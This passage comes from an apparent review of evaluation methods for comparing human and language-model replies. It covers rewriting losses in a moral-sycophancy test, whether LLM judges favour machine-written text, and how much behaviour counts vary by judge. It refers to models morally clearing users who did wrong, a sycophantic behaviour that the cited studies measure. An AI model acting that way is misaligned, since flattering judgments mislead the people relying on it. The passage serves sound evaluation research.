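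This test requires accurate rewriting but no human answers. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If the rewritten version leaves out what the person did wrong, a model that clears them may be judging that version correctly. Using only the faithful versions lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial.

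### Whether evaluators favour machine-written text

An LLM judge that prefers the way language models write would give chatbots an unfair advantage over people. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research that found that LLM judges prefer their own style, but the judge in Lu and colleagues' study preferred the human replies, as the participants did. In Hamna and colleagues' study, Sarvam-M did not favour its own answers either.

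A judge can prefer human replies and still be biased towards machine-written ones. If people choose the human reply 80% of the time and a judge chooses it 65% of the time, the judge favours machine-written replies by 15 percentage points relative to people. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between the judge's and the participants' preferences across turns, but a constant bias of this kind would not affect this correlation.

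The judge may also have been worse at evaluating machine-written text. Before Lu and colleagues added six rated examples to its instructions, Gemini's overall quality scores correlated at 0.63 with people's ratings for the human replies, but at 0.00 for the model's. With only 23 replies of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about -0.41 to 0.41. None of the three smaller judges showed a comparable difference on overall quality. With the examples, Gemini no longer showed this weakness, and its correlation was 0.66 for the model's replies and 0.52 for the human ones.

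In *ELEPHANT*, GPT-4o labelled its own advice along with that of the other models, and did not label its own more leniently. It put its own rate of indirect advice 78 points above the human rate, compared with an average of 63 points for all 11 models. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other models as judges. But recognising indirect advice is a narrower task than choosing the better of two replies, where a judge's preferences can have more influence.

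Kamoi and colleagues' results show that even counts of behaviours can depend heavily on the judge. On the same 1,080 turns, the students marked an average of 10.4 as redundant and o4-mini marked 12, but Claude Opus 4 marked 48 and GPT-5.1 marked between 66 and 79, depending on its settings. A judge that marks so many more turns as redundant could change the size of the measured gap between people and models, or even reverse it if the judge is stricter with one group.
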